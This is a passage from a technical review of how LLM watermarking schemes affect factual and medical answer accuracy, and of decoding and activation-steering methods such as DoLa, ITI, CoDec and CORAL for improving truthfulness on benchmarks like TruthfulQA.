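| Green list with DeCoRe | 3.2 | 6.74 |
| Green list with both repairs | 0.9 | 5.35 |

DoLa gave the most fluent watermarked text, as measured by perplexity, but it was the least accurate of these methods and lost about ten times as many facts as the two repairs combined.

The same table weakens the claim that fluency scores miss the damage altogether. The green list raised average perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98, so the typical probability of a chosen token fell from about 69% to 8%. A developer who checked perplexity would have known that something was wrong, but not that it affected factual accuracy.

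Rieff and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their medical tests. Perplexity rose with watermark strength on every model, but the size of the rise did not predict how much accuracy fell. Gemma 3 12B had clearly higher perplexity under the green-list watermark but lost no accuracy. UltraMedical-70B, a medical model, lost 31 points of accuracy under another watermark, although its perplexity rose only moderately.

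### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Rieff and colleagues used 2,000 questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 2,000 from MedXpertQA-MM, whose questions come with images such as X-rays. The models explained their reasoning before they chose an option. The five watermarks were the green list, Gumbel-max, SynthID, DiPmark and a newer method that strengthens its signal while keeping perplexity within a set limit. For the detailed audit, each watermark ran at the lowest strength that reached about 99% detectability.

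An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checked each response for eight kinds of defect, including invented terms and real terms used wrongly. It was not told whether the response had a watermark or which option was correct. A right answer with any of these defects counted as faulty-but-correct.

Accuracy mostly held. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, stayed close to their unmarked scores at nearly every setting. There were exceptions, such as the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, which fell from 73.8% to 54.9% under a strong green list. The audit found more damage. These are its results for Phi-4:

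| Watermark | Accuracy change (points) | Faulty-but-correct rate | Invented terms per 100 questions | Misused terms per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.4% | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| DiPmark | −0.9 | 15.0% | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Gumbel-max | −2.5 | 17.9% | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| Green list | −0.7 | 20.9% | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Perplexity budget | −8.6 | 21.0% | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| SynthID | −3.2 | 26.3% | 6.9 | 12.1 |

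Some errors in the audit are easier to spot than others. The perplexity-budget watermark added about 70 misspelled terms per 100 questions on Phi-4, which most readers would notice. But a reader needs medical knowledge to spot the error in a response that says benzodiazepines keep certain channels in nerve cells open for longer, when they actually make the channels open more often.

Phi-4 was one of the two text models that watermarking degraded most. For Llama 3.1 70B, SynthID raised the faulty-but-correct rate only from 8.1% to 9.3%. Small and medically specialised models generally did worse, which gives some reason to expect less damage in the largest commercial systems, which Rieff and colleagues could not test.

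The SynthID result also depends on its setting. SynthID needed five candidates per tournament match to reach 99% detectability on Phi-4, which gives up the guarantee that comes with two. The share of Phi-4's right answers that rested on a confidently stated false premise stayed near 14% up to 84% detectability, then rose to 19% at 97% and 25% at 99%. Under the green list, the share rose steadily from 14% at the weakest setting to 22% at the strongest. A developer who can accept a lower detection rate may therefore avoid most of this damage with SynthID.

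A physician checked the AI judge by reviewing 500 single responses and 150 pairs without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. Rieff and colleagues measured agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for invented terms, 0.76 for confident errors and 0.42 for misused terms, so the last column of the table is the least certain. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the first about as well as the physician did on these medical terms.

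Accuracy on the image questions also stayed stable, but this is harder to interpret because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. MedGemma-4B got 24.4% of five-option questions right without a watermark, when guessing would give 20%. The audit is more informative. For Lingshu-7B, a medical model, SynthID raised the number of claims that contradicted the image from 0.77 to 1.05 per question and added 39 invented terms per 100 questions. The larger general-purpose models showed no significant change in their claims about the images.

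Rieff and colleagues also report that when the watermarked and unmarked responses both chose the right answer, up to 40% of the pairs gave diagnostic explanations that could not both be true. This figure comes from the weak image models, and the paper gives no comparable figure for two unmarked runs on the same question. A model that is close to guessing may well justify the same answer differently each time, so it is unclear how much of the 40% the watermark caused.

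### Errors that start at one decision

Rieff and colleagues suggest that much of this damage starts when a model commits to one interpretation of the evidence. To test this, they wrote the first sentence of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses to three image questions themselves and applied the watermark only to the text that followed.

In one question, a child has kidney disease after a streptococcal infection, and the planted sentence described damage typical of a different disease. Without a watermark, the model usually rejected this sentence, and its accuracy over 200 trials fell only from 64.0% to 60.7%. With the perplexity-budget watermark, accuracy fell to 43.5%. In another question, a helpful first sentence raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, but a green-list watermark lowered it to 38.0%.

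The experiment fits Ye and colleagues' account of drift, since an early choice affects everything that follows. But Rieff and colleagues picked the three questions by hand. They also don't report accuracy for a watermarked model without the planted sentence, so some of the loss may be the watermark's ordinary effect on a hard question.

### Watermarking the hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of working, usually hidden from the user, before the final answer. A developer can watermark both parts or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two options on four such models with a green list at three strengths. These are the MedQA results at the highest strength, a bias of 5:

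| Model | Accuracy, no watermark | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, reasoning and answer | Added length, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | 36% |

The models kept going back over the same points when their reasoning was watermarked. One repeatedly returned to a calcium level it had already identified as normal. The judge rated the watermarked reasoning as much less efficient and less precise in its terms, though the reasoning usually still supported the model's answer.

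Qwen 3.5-27B is the exception to the pattern of stable accuracy. It had the highest score without a watermark but lost 17.5 points when the watermark covered its reasoning at the strongest setting. The limit of 10,000 tokens per response may be one cause, since a model that keeps rechecking its work can reach the limit before it answers. At a bias of 3, its accuracy barely changed and the detector still caught 99% of its answers, so the strongest setting improved detection very little.

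Watermarking only the final answer did not affect the reasoning and changed the total length by 4% or less. Rieff and colleagues call this option "essentially free". The judge's ratings support that, although accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.1 points at the highest strength. Detection was also somewhat weaker, at 92% to 99%, compared with 99% or more when the watermark covered everything. The side effects are probably small because the model has already reached its answer by the time the watermark begins to act. Phi-4 and the other models without a separate reasoning stage don't have this option, because their reasoning is part of the text the user reads.

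### The dispute over an earlier medical study

Both 2026 studies build on and criticise *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025), which tested four watermarks on medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered health questions, continued medical passages and summarised patients' questions. GPT-4o scored the output for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy.

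On the main model, Meditron-7B, the watermarks lowered relevance by 12.4% on average, coherence by 11.6% and accuracy by 11.1%. Hastuti and colleagues conclude that damage to facts is often worse than damage to coherence. The averages don't support this for accuracy, which fell slightly less than coherence. Their results do show that automatic scores reveal little. Automatic measures of coherence, such as perplexity, barely correlated with human ratings of coherence (0.07), whereas GPT-4o's coherence scores correlated at 0.70. An automatic test of factual consistency even scored answers with the green-list watermark slightly higher than unmarked ones.

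Rieff and colleagues call the study's findings unreliable and make three objections. Hastuti and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper allows a partial check of the objections.

The first objection is that the experiments ran instruction-tuned models without a chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin. The models did receive bare questions with no instructions. But the main model, Meditron-7B, was further pretrained on medical text, not trained on conversations, so the objection does not apply to it as stated. A bare question is still a poor way to get a careful answer from such a model, which may simply continue the text.

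Rieff and colleagues also object that a cap of 25 tokens made the outputs too short for reliable detection. The paper they criticize describes answers of about 200 tokens and summaries of under 100, and its detection results also suggest outputs longer than 25 tokens. With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, about 80% of the tokens in ordinary watermarked text are green. A 25-token text would then have about 20 green tokens, giving z = (20 − 12.5) / 2.5 = 3, which unmarked texts sometimes approach by chance. Yet the detector caught 99.5% of Meditron's green-list answers without flagging any unmarked text. Unless the experiments differed from their description, the objection looks mistaken.

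The remaining objection, that there was no paired unmarked baseline for measuring invented content, is partly right. GPT-4o scored watermarked and unmarked answers side by side, so the drops in quality have a baseline. But Hastuti and colleagues count new disease terms only in watermarked text, where they report about four per 200 tokens compared with a reference answer written by people. A model can use a correct term that the reference omits, so many of these terms may have nothing to do with the watermark. Their other measure, the share of disease terms that differ in meaning from those in the reference, is compared with unmarked text. It rose by 0.6 points under DiPmark and by about 3 points under the green list and SWEET.

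## The view that changing the decoder can make answers more truthful

Watermark designers and their critics regard a change in accuracy as an unwanted side effect, but other researchers change the decoder to make answers more truthful. They argue that a model often holds information that its answers do not reflect, and that a different decoding method could bring it out. In 2023 two such methods raised scores on a truthfulness benchmark by 12 to 33 percentage points. Later tests on newer models have been much less favourable, and part of the original gain came from changes in how often the models declined to answer.

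### TruthfulQA and its two scores

Most of this work relies on a single benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A model that imitates human text will tend to repeat the misconception.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and as informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. A model that always answered "No comment" would therefore score 100% on truthfulness, but none of its answers would be informative. The best model in the original tests, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

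Researchers usually combine the truthfulness and informativeness scores in one of two ways, so that a model cannot score well just by declining to answer. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions, gets 25 right and gets 35 wrong. It is truthful on 65%, since declining counts as truthful, and informative on 60%. Some papers report the share of answers that are both, which is 25%, and others multiply the two averages, which gives 39%. The second method favors models that often decline, so combined scores from different papers may not be comparable.

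The benchmark has other problems. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of its questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the set partly targets the weaknesses of one old model. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues also intended the test for models that had not seen its questions, but several of the methods below learn from those questions.

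The original automatic judge was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, note that OpenAI no longer offers it, so newer papers use a different judge or the multiple-choice version. In that version, the experimenter compares the probabilities that the model being tested gives to prewritten true and false answers, instead of having it write its own.

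### Subtracting a weaker prediction

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced the idea behind several of these methods. It runs a large "expert" model alongside a small "amateur" and favours tokens that the expert finds much more likely than the amateur does:

score(x) = log [p_expert(x) / p_amateur(x)]

The original aim was more fluent and coherent text. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, turned the idea towards facts and replaced the amateur with an earlier stage of the same model. A language model computes its prediction in a stack of layers, and the last step, which produces token probabilities, also works on the output of an earlier layer. The result is a rough guide to what the model would predict if it stopped there. At each token, DoLa takes four steps:

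1. It computes the final layer's probabilities, q_N, and those of a set of earlier layers.
2. It picks the earlier layer, M, whose probabilities differ most from the final ones.
3. It removes every token whose final probability is below a tenth of the top token's.
4. It scores each remaining token by log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)] and applies the softmax.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible city name at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows in the later layers. With invented numbers, and with the rest of the vocabulary left out, the calculation looks like this:

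| Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 18% |
| Olympia | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 82% |
| Tacoma | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 | removed |

Ordinary greedy decoding would pick Seattle, and DoLa picks Olympia. Without the third step, DoLa would pick Tacoma, because it favors tokens whose probability grows between layers, and a tiny probability can grow twentyfold and still be tiny. The 82% measures this growth, so it is no longer a confidence figure in the usual sense.

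### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

The original DoLa results come from Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, and are now mainly of historical interest. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 points. Because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, subtracting the refusal rate from the truth score gives a rough estimate of how many questions each model actually got right:

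| Model | Decoding | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Ordinary | 27.5% | 69.6% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | DoLa | 41.5% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA 33B | Ordinary | 24.4% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | Contrastive decoding | 18.8% | 18.5% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA 33B | DoLa | 48.2% | 43.6% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | Ordinary | 31.1% | 49.8% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | Contrastive decoding | 30.4% | 25.0% | 44.6% |
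| LLaMA 65B | DoLa | 49.5% | 45.7% | 4.8% |

On the 7B model, DoLa mostly replaced wrong answers with right ones. It made the 33B model answer far more often. Most of the extra answers were right, but wrong answers also rose by 6 points, and the truth score fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Contrastive decoding halved the 33B model's wrong answers, but only by making it decline nearly two thirds of the questions, and the model gave fewer right answers than before.

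Chuang and colleagues include an example in which DoLa, a method meant to increase truthfulness, replaced an abstention with a confident claim. When the 33B model was asked about the effects of red shoes, its answer under ordinary decoding was "I have no comment." With DoLa, its answer was that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily. The judge marked this as false, though that is debatable.

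The reason may have little to do with facts, since the prompt itself suggested "I have no comment" as a reply. Chuang and colleagues suspect that contrastive decoding favoured the phrase because the 33B expert follows instructions better than the 7B amateur, so subtracting the amateur's scores from the expert's made replies that follow the prompt more likely. DoLa ran with a repetition penalty, which could discourage the phrase if the penalty also applied to words in the prompt.

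### DoLa on newer models

Da Silva and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found a scoring error in the original DoLa evaluation. An answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are never positive, so extra words cannot raise it. DoLa's raw scores are log ratios, which can be positive. The original evaluation summed them without first applying the softmax, so an answer could gain or lose points just for being longer. On LLaMA 7B, the share of probability on true answers had appeared to rise from 41% to 64%, but rose only to 52% once the error was fixed.

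That is still a substantial gain, but among the other nine models only Pythia 6.9B showed a similar one. Llama 3 did not improve at 8 or 70 billion parameters. On Qwen 2 72B, the share of questions on which the best true answer ranked first fell from 44% to 39%. These figures use the best DoLa settings for each model, which should have favoured the method. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa helped little because the probabilities of true and false answers began to rise at the same layer in the models they examined, so subtracting an earlier layer does little to distinguish them.

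The multiple-choice test cannot show refusals. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, had newer models write their answers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Separating their scores in the same way gives these results for ordinary decoding and DoLa:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% → 55.0% | 34.0% → 28.3% | 13.5% → 16.8% |
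| Mistral 7B | 52.5% → 51.5% | 27.3% → 27.8% | 20.3% → 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.5% → 42.3% | 42.5% → 27.3% | 6.0% → 30.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.5% → 28.3% | 31.0% → 17.3% | 22.5% → 54.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.0% → 35.8% | 27.3% → 20.8% | 18.8% → 43.5% |

DoLa raised the truth scores of all three Qwen models by 6.5 to 15 points, but the models got fewer questions right. The gain came entirely from refusals. LLaMA 33B, by contrast, answered more questions with DoLa, and nobody could have predicted from the formula whether a model would answer more or fewer. Only Llama 3.1 8B showed the intended effect, and it was modest.

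Subbalakshmi and colleagues propose CoCoA, a method that generates several short continuations where the model is unsure and penalises those on which its middle layers disagree. On Llama 3.1 8B, CoCoA raised the truth score from 66% to 80%. But the score was already 76% with the penalty set to zero, so most of the rise came from comparing whole phrases instead of single tokens. Comparing phrases without the penalty raised refusals from 13.5% to 23.3% and left the number of right answers almost unchanged. Adding the penalty then increased the share of right answers by about 5 points.

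### Shifting activations towards truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, took a different route and changed the activations themselves. Their method, ITI, works on attention heads, the small units within each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. It has four steps:

1. Run question-and-answer pairs with known labels through the model and record each head's output, x, at the last token. Li and colleagues made 5,918 such pairs from TruthfulQA.
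2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is true as sigmoid(θ · x). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting, and for each one find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average on true ones.
4. While the model generates text, push each chosen head in that direction at every token.

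The push is

new output = x + α × σ × direction

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction and α sets the strength. Li and colleagues chose an α of 15.

Many heads carried no usable signal, but the best probe classified 83.3% of unseen pairs correctly. The model's written answers were truthful less than a third of the time, and Li and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model "knows" more than its answers show. The comparison favors the probe, which only has to label a finished answer as true or false and would get about half right by guessing, while the model has to produce its own answer.

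ITI raised LLaMA 7B's truth score from 31.6% to 49.1%. A much simpler method, putting a few TruthfulQA questions and their correct answers in the prompt, achieved 49.5% and had a higher combined score than ITI (49.5% against 43.5%). ITI barely changed the multiple-choice score, which went from 25.7% to 25.9%. With ITI, the model wrote more truthful answers but ranked true and false ones much as before, so at least part of the gain was probably a change in style or in willingness to commit.

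The results were stronger on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Its truth score doubled to 66.6%, and nearly all its truthful answers were informative. On Vicuna, a similar model, the truth score rose by 33 points but the combined score rose by only 22.5, so more of its truthful answers gave no information. Li and colleagues also found that a stronger intervention produced more replies of "I have no comment".

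In a test of whether the effect carried over to other questions, LLaMA 7B's accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three more benchmarks, without any retraining of the probes. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, the model had to choose between one true and one false answer. Its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### The CoDec replication

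Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, tested ITI on other models while developing an alternative, CoDec. CoDec reads the activations without changing them. A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, estimates from the last layer how likely the answer is to be correct. At each step, CoDec takes the seven most probable tokens and gives each the score

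0.3 × token probability + 0.7 × estimated confidence

Suppose the question is where the Pilgrims first landed, and "Plymouth" has probability 0.60 and confidence 0.30, while "Provincetown" has probability 0.25 and confidence 0.70. Their scores are 0.39 and 0.57, so CoDec picks Provincetown, which is correct. When the answer is complete, the classifier rates it as a whole, and CoDec keeps it only if its rating is higher than that of the ordinary greedy answer.

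The table gives estimates for TruthfulQA, treating every uninformative answer as a refusal:

| Model | Decoding | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Ordinary | 29.4% | 65.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | ITI | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | CoDec | 51.5% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 40.0% | 41.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | ITI | 27.9% | 65.4% | 6.6% |
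| Llama 3 8B | CoDec | 54.9% | 16.2% | 28.9% |

ITI helped Llama 2 13B, mostly by increasing the number of right answers. On Llama 3 8B, it removed about two thirds of the refusals but also produced fewer right answers, so wrong answers rose by 24 points. The result depends on the set-up as well as the model. Liu and colleagues used a different prompt and found the directions using wrong answers sampled from the models rather than written by people. With these changes, ITI slightly improved Llama 3 8B's truth score but lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.7% to 61.3%.

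CoDec's gain on TruthfulQA comes from both more right answers and more refusals. On four other question sets, it changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that CoDec can bring out facts a model has learned but cannot supply facts it hasn't, which would explain why it works best against popular misconceptions. Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned to favour answers phrased as denials of a false premise ("There is no evidence that..."), which are often right on the TruthfulQA questions it was trained on.

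### When the supplied text disagrees

A method that makes a model rely more on what it learned in training could make it rely less on a document in its prompt. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested this on Llama 2 Chat with MQuAKE, a set of questions that come with deliberately false statements. For example, one prompt contains the statement that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and a question whose answer depends on it.

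Besides DoLa and ITI, they tested ICD, which subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model made to give false answers, and TruthX, which edits the model's internal states. These are the results for the 7B model, with ten worked examples in the MQuAKE prompt:

| Method | TruthfulQA, best true answer ranked first | MQuAKE, answers that follow the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 81.3% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% |
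| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 64.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 32.7% |

Every method lowered faithfulness, including the two that did not improve this TruthfulQA score. TruthX had the largest gain in factuality and by far the largest loss in faithfulness. On the 13B model, contrastive decoding lowered the MQuAKE score from 86.1% to 67.1%.

Part of this drop is arguably intended, since the supplied statements are false. But the drop is still a problem for a system that answers from company records or recent news, where the document is right and what the model learned in training is out of date.

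A preference for true facts can't explain all of the loss, though. Subbalakshmi and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 14B ordinary questions from Natural Questions along with a supporting passage, and DoLa lowered the share of truthful answers from 89.8% to 81.3%. DoLa also lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 47.4% on a version of the test modified to invite errors. Ye and colleagues also supplied passages in their tests on watermarked text, where DoLa recovered only about a quarter of the lost facts.

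In Bi and colleagues' factuality tests, too, answering fewer prompts may have raised the score. On a benchmark that checks each statement in a longer response, DoLa raised the 13B model's share of correct statements from 52.5% to 59.8%, but the share of prompts the model responded to fell from 77.0% to 55.8%.

### Correcting the probabilities of fixed options

A more recent method, CORAL, is meant to improve both accuracy and calibration. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tested it on multiple-choice questions with three 7B models. For each option, a probe uses the model's activations to predict the error in the model's probability, p. This error is 1 − p for the correct option and −p for every other option. CORAL centres the predicted errors so that they sum to zero, adds them to the original probabilities, sets any negative results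 to zero and rescales.

If four options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.30, +0.40, −0.05 and −0.05, the new probabilities are 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05, and the answer changes from the first option to the second. The method changes only the final probabilities, not the activations, although Miao and colleagues call it steering.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, CORAL raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and cut its expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.033. On RACE, a reading test, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, and the calibration error, already low, stayed at about 0.03. ITI, which Miao and colleagues ran for comparison, lowered MMLU accuracy by 2 to 3 points on all three models.

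The probe also worked on tests it was not trained on. After training on RACE and a set of common-sense questions, it raised Mistral's accuracy by about 12 points on each of two science tests. Accuracy rose by about 1 point on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and on a mathematics test, but calibration improved sharply on both. This makes it less likely that the probe had only learned the style of one benchmark.

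The model cannot decline to answer here, so the gain does consist of more right answers. Its bearing on truthfulness is less clear, because the model's original probability for an option depends partly on the option's length and wording, and a probe could correct for this without drawing out any hidden knowledge. Miao and colleagues also do not compare CORAL with temperature scaling, a simpler method that fits a single temperature to bring confidence into line with accuracy. Temperature scaling cannot change which option ranks first, but it might have achieved much of the calibration gain on MMLU.

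CORAL needs 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions for training and a fixed list of answer options. A chatbot writing free text has no such list, so its developer could not use CORAL in this form to correct a wrong date or to decide when the model should output "I don't know".

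## Does a watermark that preserves probabilities also preserve facts?

In theory, a distribution-preserving watermark cannot change expected accuracy. Yet when Ye and colleagues tested three such watermarks on Llama 3.1 8B at 90% detectability, accuracy fell by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Another watermark of this kind, δ-reweighting, turned 7.1% of answers from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.6 points. The paper's interval for that loss, 3.1 to 3.9 points, looks too narrow for 1,000 answers. The usual formula gives about 1.6 to 5.6, which still excludes zero.

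The guarantee is a theorem, so either one of its conditions failed in these tests or something besides the watermark differed between the two runs. Exam scores from Rieff and colleagues make the puzzle sharper. These are their MedQA accuracies at the settings that preserve probabilities:

| Model | No watermark | Gumbel-max | DiPmark | SynthID, two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.2% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
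| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 68.5% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 81.5% | 82.5% | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Nine of the 18 watermarked scores are higher than the corresponding unmarked score and nine are lower, with an average change of −0.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, because its drops under Gumbel-max and DiPmark are too large to attribute to the sampling of 2,000 questions. However, the paper's audit lists a drop of only 1.6 points for the same model under DiPmark.

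### One secret key and a shared opening

The guarantee averages over all possible keys, while a company uses one secret key or a few. This usually matters less than it sounds, because the random numbers also depend on the last few tokens, so they change with the context. If 1,000 answers use different words just before their facts, each gets a separate draw, and the lucky and unlucky draws should roughly cancel out.

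They may not cancel if many answers share a context. Chat software wraps every prompt in the same template, which ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. If the hash covers only the last four tokens, the first token of every reply can get the same random numbers. The SynthID code in the Transformers library should have a similar effect because, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), it starts each reply with an empty context rather than tokens from the prompt.

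Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the right answer is "No" for 700 of them, and the model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.60. Without a watermark it should get about 600 right. As calculated earlier, one round of SynthID's tournament changes 0.60 to 0.84 if the right answer has the higher score and to 0.36 if the wrong one does. With the same scores for every question, the expected results are:

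| Word with the higher score | "No" questions right | "Yes" questions right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 588 | 108 | 696 |
| "Yes" | 252 | 252 | 504 |
| Neither (half of all keys) | 420 | 180 | 600 |

The average over keys is exactly 600, as guaranteed. But a researcher whose only key favoured "Yes" would report a loss of almost 10 points, and the usual margin of error of about 3 points would make the result look reliable. If the watermark had drawn new scores for each question, the total would have stayed near 600 under almost any key.

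This example is an inference from how the hash works, and none of the tests discussed here measured the effect. The closest support is in Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024). *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* showed that one key shifts the output in similar ways for prompts with similar output probabilities. Rieff and colleagues left the first four tokens of each reply unmarked, which removes the problem at the first token, but it could return at the fifth if many replies open with the same phrase.

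A shared key may help explain their finding that Phi-4's faulty-but-correct rate rose under DiPmark. The rise was statistically significant, but they point out that it occurred at a fixed key. The rate also rose, by 1.0 to 1.7 points, on the other five text models in the table. Four of the six models are built on Llama 3 and share its vocabulary. If the key was the same throughout, those four received the same random numbers in the same contexts, which makes the six increases weaker evidence than six independent ones. Of the seven image models, the rate rose on three and fell on four.

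An unlucky key is a poor explanation for the losses that Ye and colleagues found. SynthID-style, Gumbel-max and DiPmark watermarks all lowered accuracy on Llama, Mistral and Qwen at each of three levels of detectability, for 27 losses in 27 comparisons. The three models divide text into tokens differently, so even a single secret key would have produced different random numbers for each, and some comparisons should have shown gains if the losses were due to chance.

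### Repeated questions and repeated contexts

A single key has a more certain effect when someone asks the same question many times. Wu, Chen and colleagues proved in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) that no detectable watermark can preserve the probabilities of many replies taken together if the replies reuse the same random numbers. The watermark leaves a signal only if those numbers change the probabilities, and the same change recurs each time the question is asked.

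For Gumbel-max, the expected share of probability that a single key moves from some tokens to others is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

In the earlier example, where Canberra had 66.5%, Sydney 24.5% and Melbourne 9.0%, this comes to 49%, because any one key puts all the probability on one city. If the leading token has 99%, the share is only about 2%. A single key therefore affects the model's factual answers much more when the model is unsure than when it is nearly certain.

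Using a new secret key for each reply would solve this, but the detector would then have to try every key. If each key wrongly flags a fraction p of unmarked texts, M keys together flag

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each key wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, checking for 100 keys would wrongly flag 63% of them. A stricter threshold for each key would fix this but miss more marked texts, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must be limited.

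A later benchmark from the same group shows how a watermark can alter individual questions without altering the average. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. In one test the model translated 1,000 texts once each. In the other it translated ten texts 1,000 times each under a fixed key, and the researchers measured how far each text's average score moved from that of the unmarked model, in either direction:

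| Condition | BLEU, 1,000 texts once each | Average shift per text, ten texts 1,000 times each |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 20.2 | 0.1 (second unmarked run) |
| SynthID | 20.4 | 2.5 |
| Green list, bias of 2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |

SynthID changed the scores of individual texts slightly more than the green list did, but its average score over many texts did not fall. If watermarking affects factual answers as it affects translations, which this benchmark did not test, a given key would make some questions consistently easier to answer correctly and others consistently harder. Repeating one of the harder questions would not remove the disadvantage.

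Contexts can also recur within one reply, so SynthID keeps a record of them and samples without the watermark when one repeats. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the proof that this preserves the model's probabilities for a single reply, and that a record kept across K replies preserves the joint probabilities of all K. A longer record presumably weakens the watermark signal, because the decoder leaves more tokens unmarked.

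*Watermark Claims Under Test* adds that in the Transformers version, the record ignores the prompt, so a phrase copied from the prompt counts as new. This should do no harm if a person wrote the phrase, because the watermark did not use random numbers to choose it. But the watermark did use random numbers to choose the words of an earlier answer in the same conversation, and a reply that quotes that answer would use the same numbers again.

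Repeated contexts probably did not cause the losses in Ye and colleagues' tests. Their decoder banned any three-token sequence from appearing twice in an answer, so a context of three or more tokens could not recur within the same answer.

### What it takes to make the signal stronger

The original Gumbel-max watermark has no strength setting. The model, prompt, temperature and length determine how strong the signal is. Ye and colleagues nevertheless report results for it at 50%, 90% and 98% detectability, and they do not explain what they changed to get from one level to the next. They list a temperature of 0.7 for all runs, except in experiments that deliberately vary watermark strength or detectability.

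Rieff and colleagues used a version with an added strength setting, δ. It picks the token with the largest value of

g + (log p) / (1 + δ)

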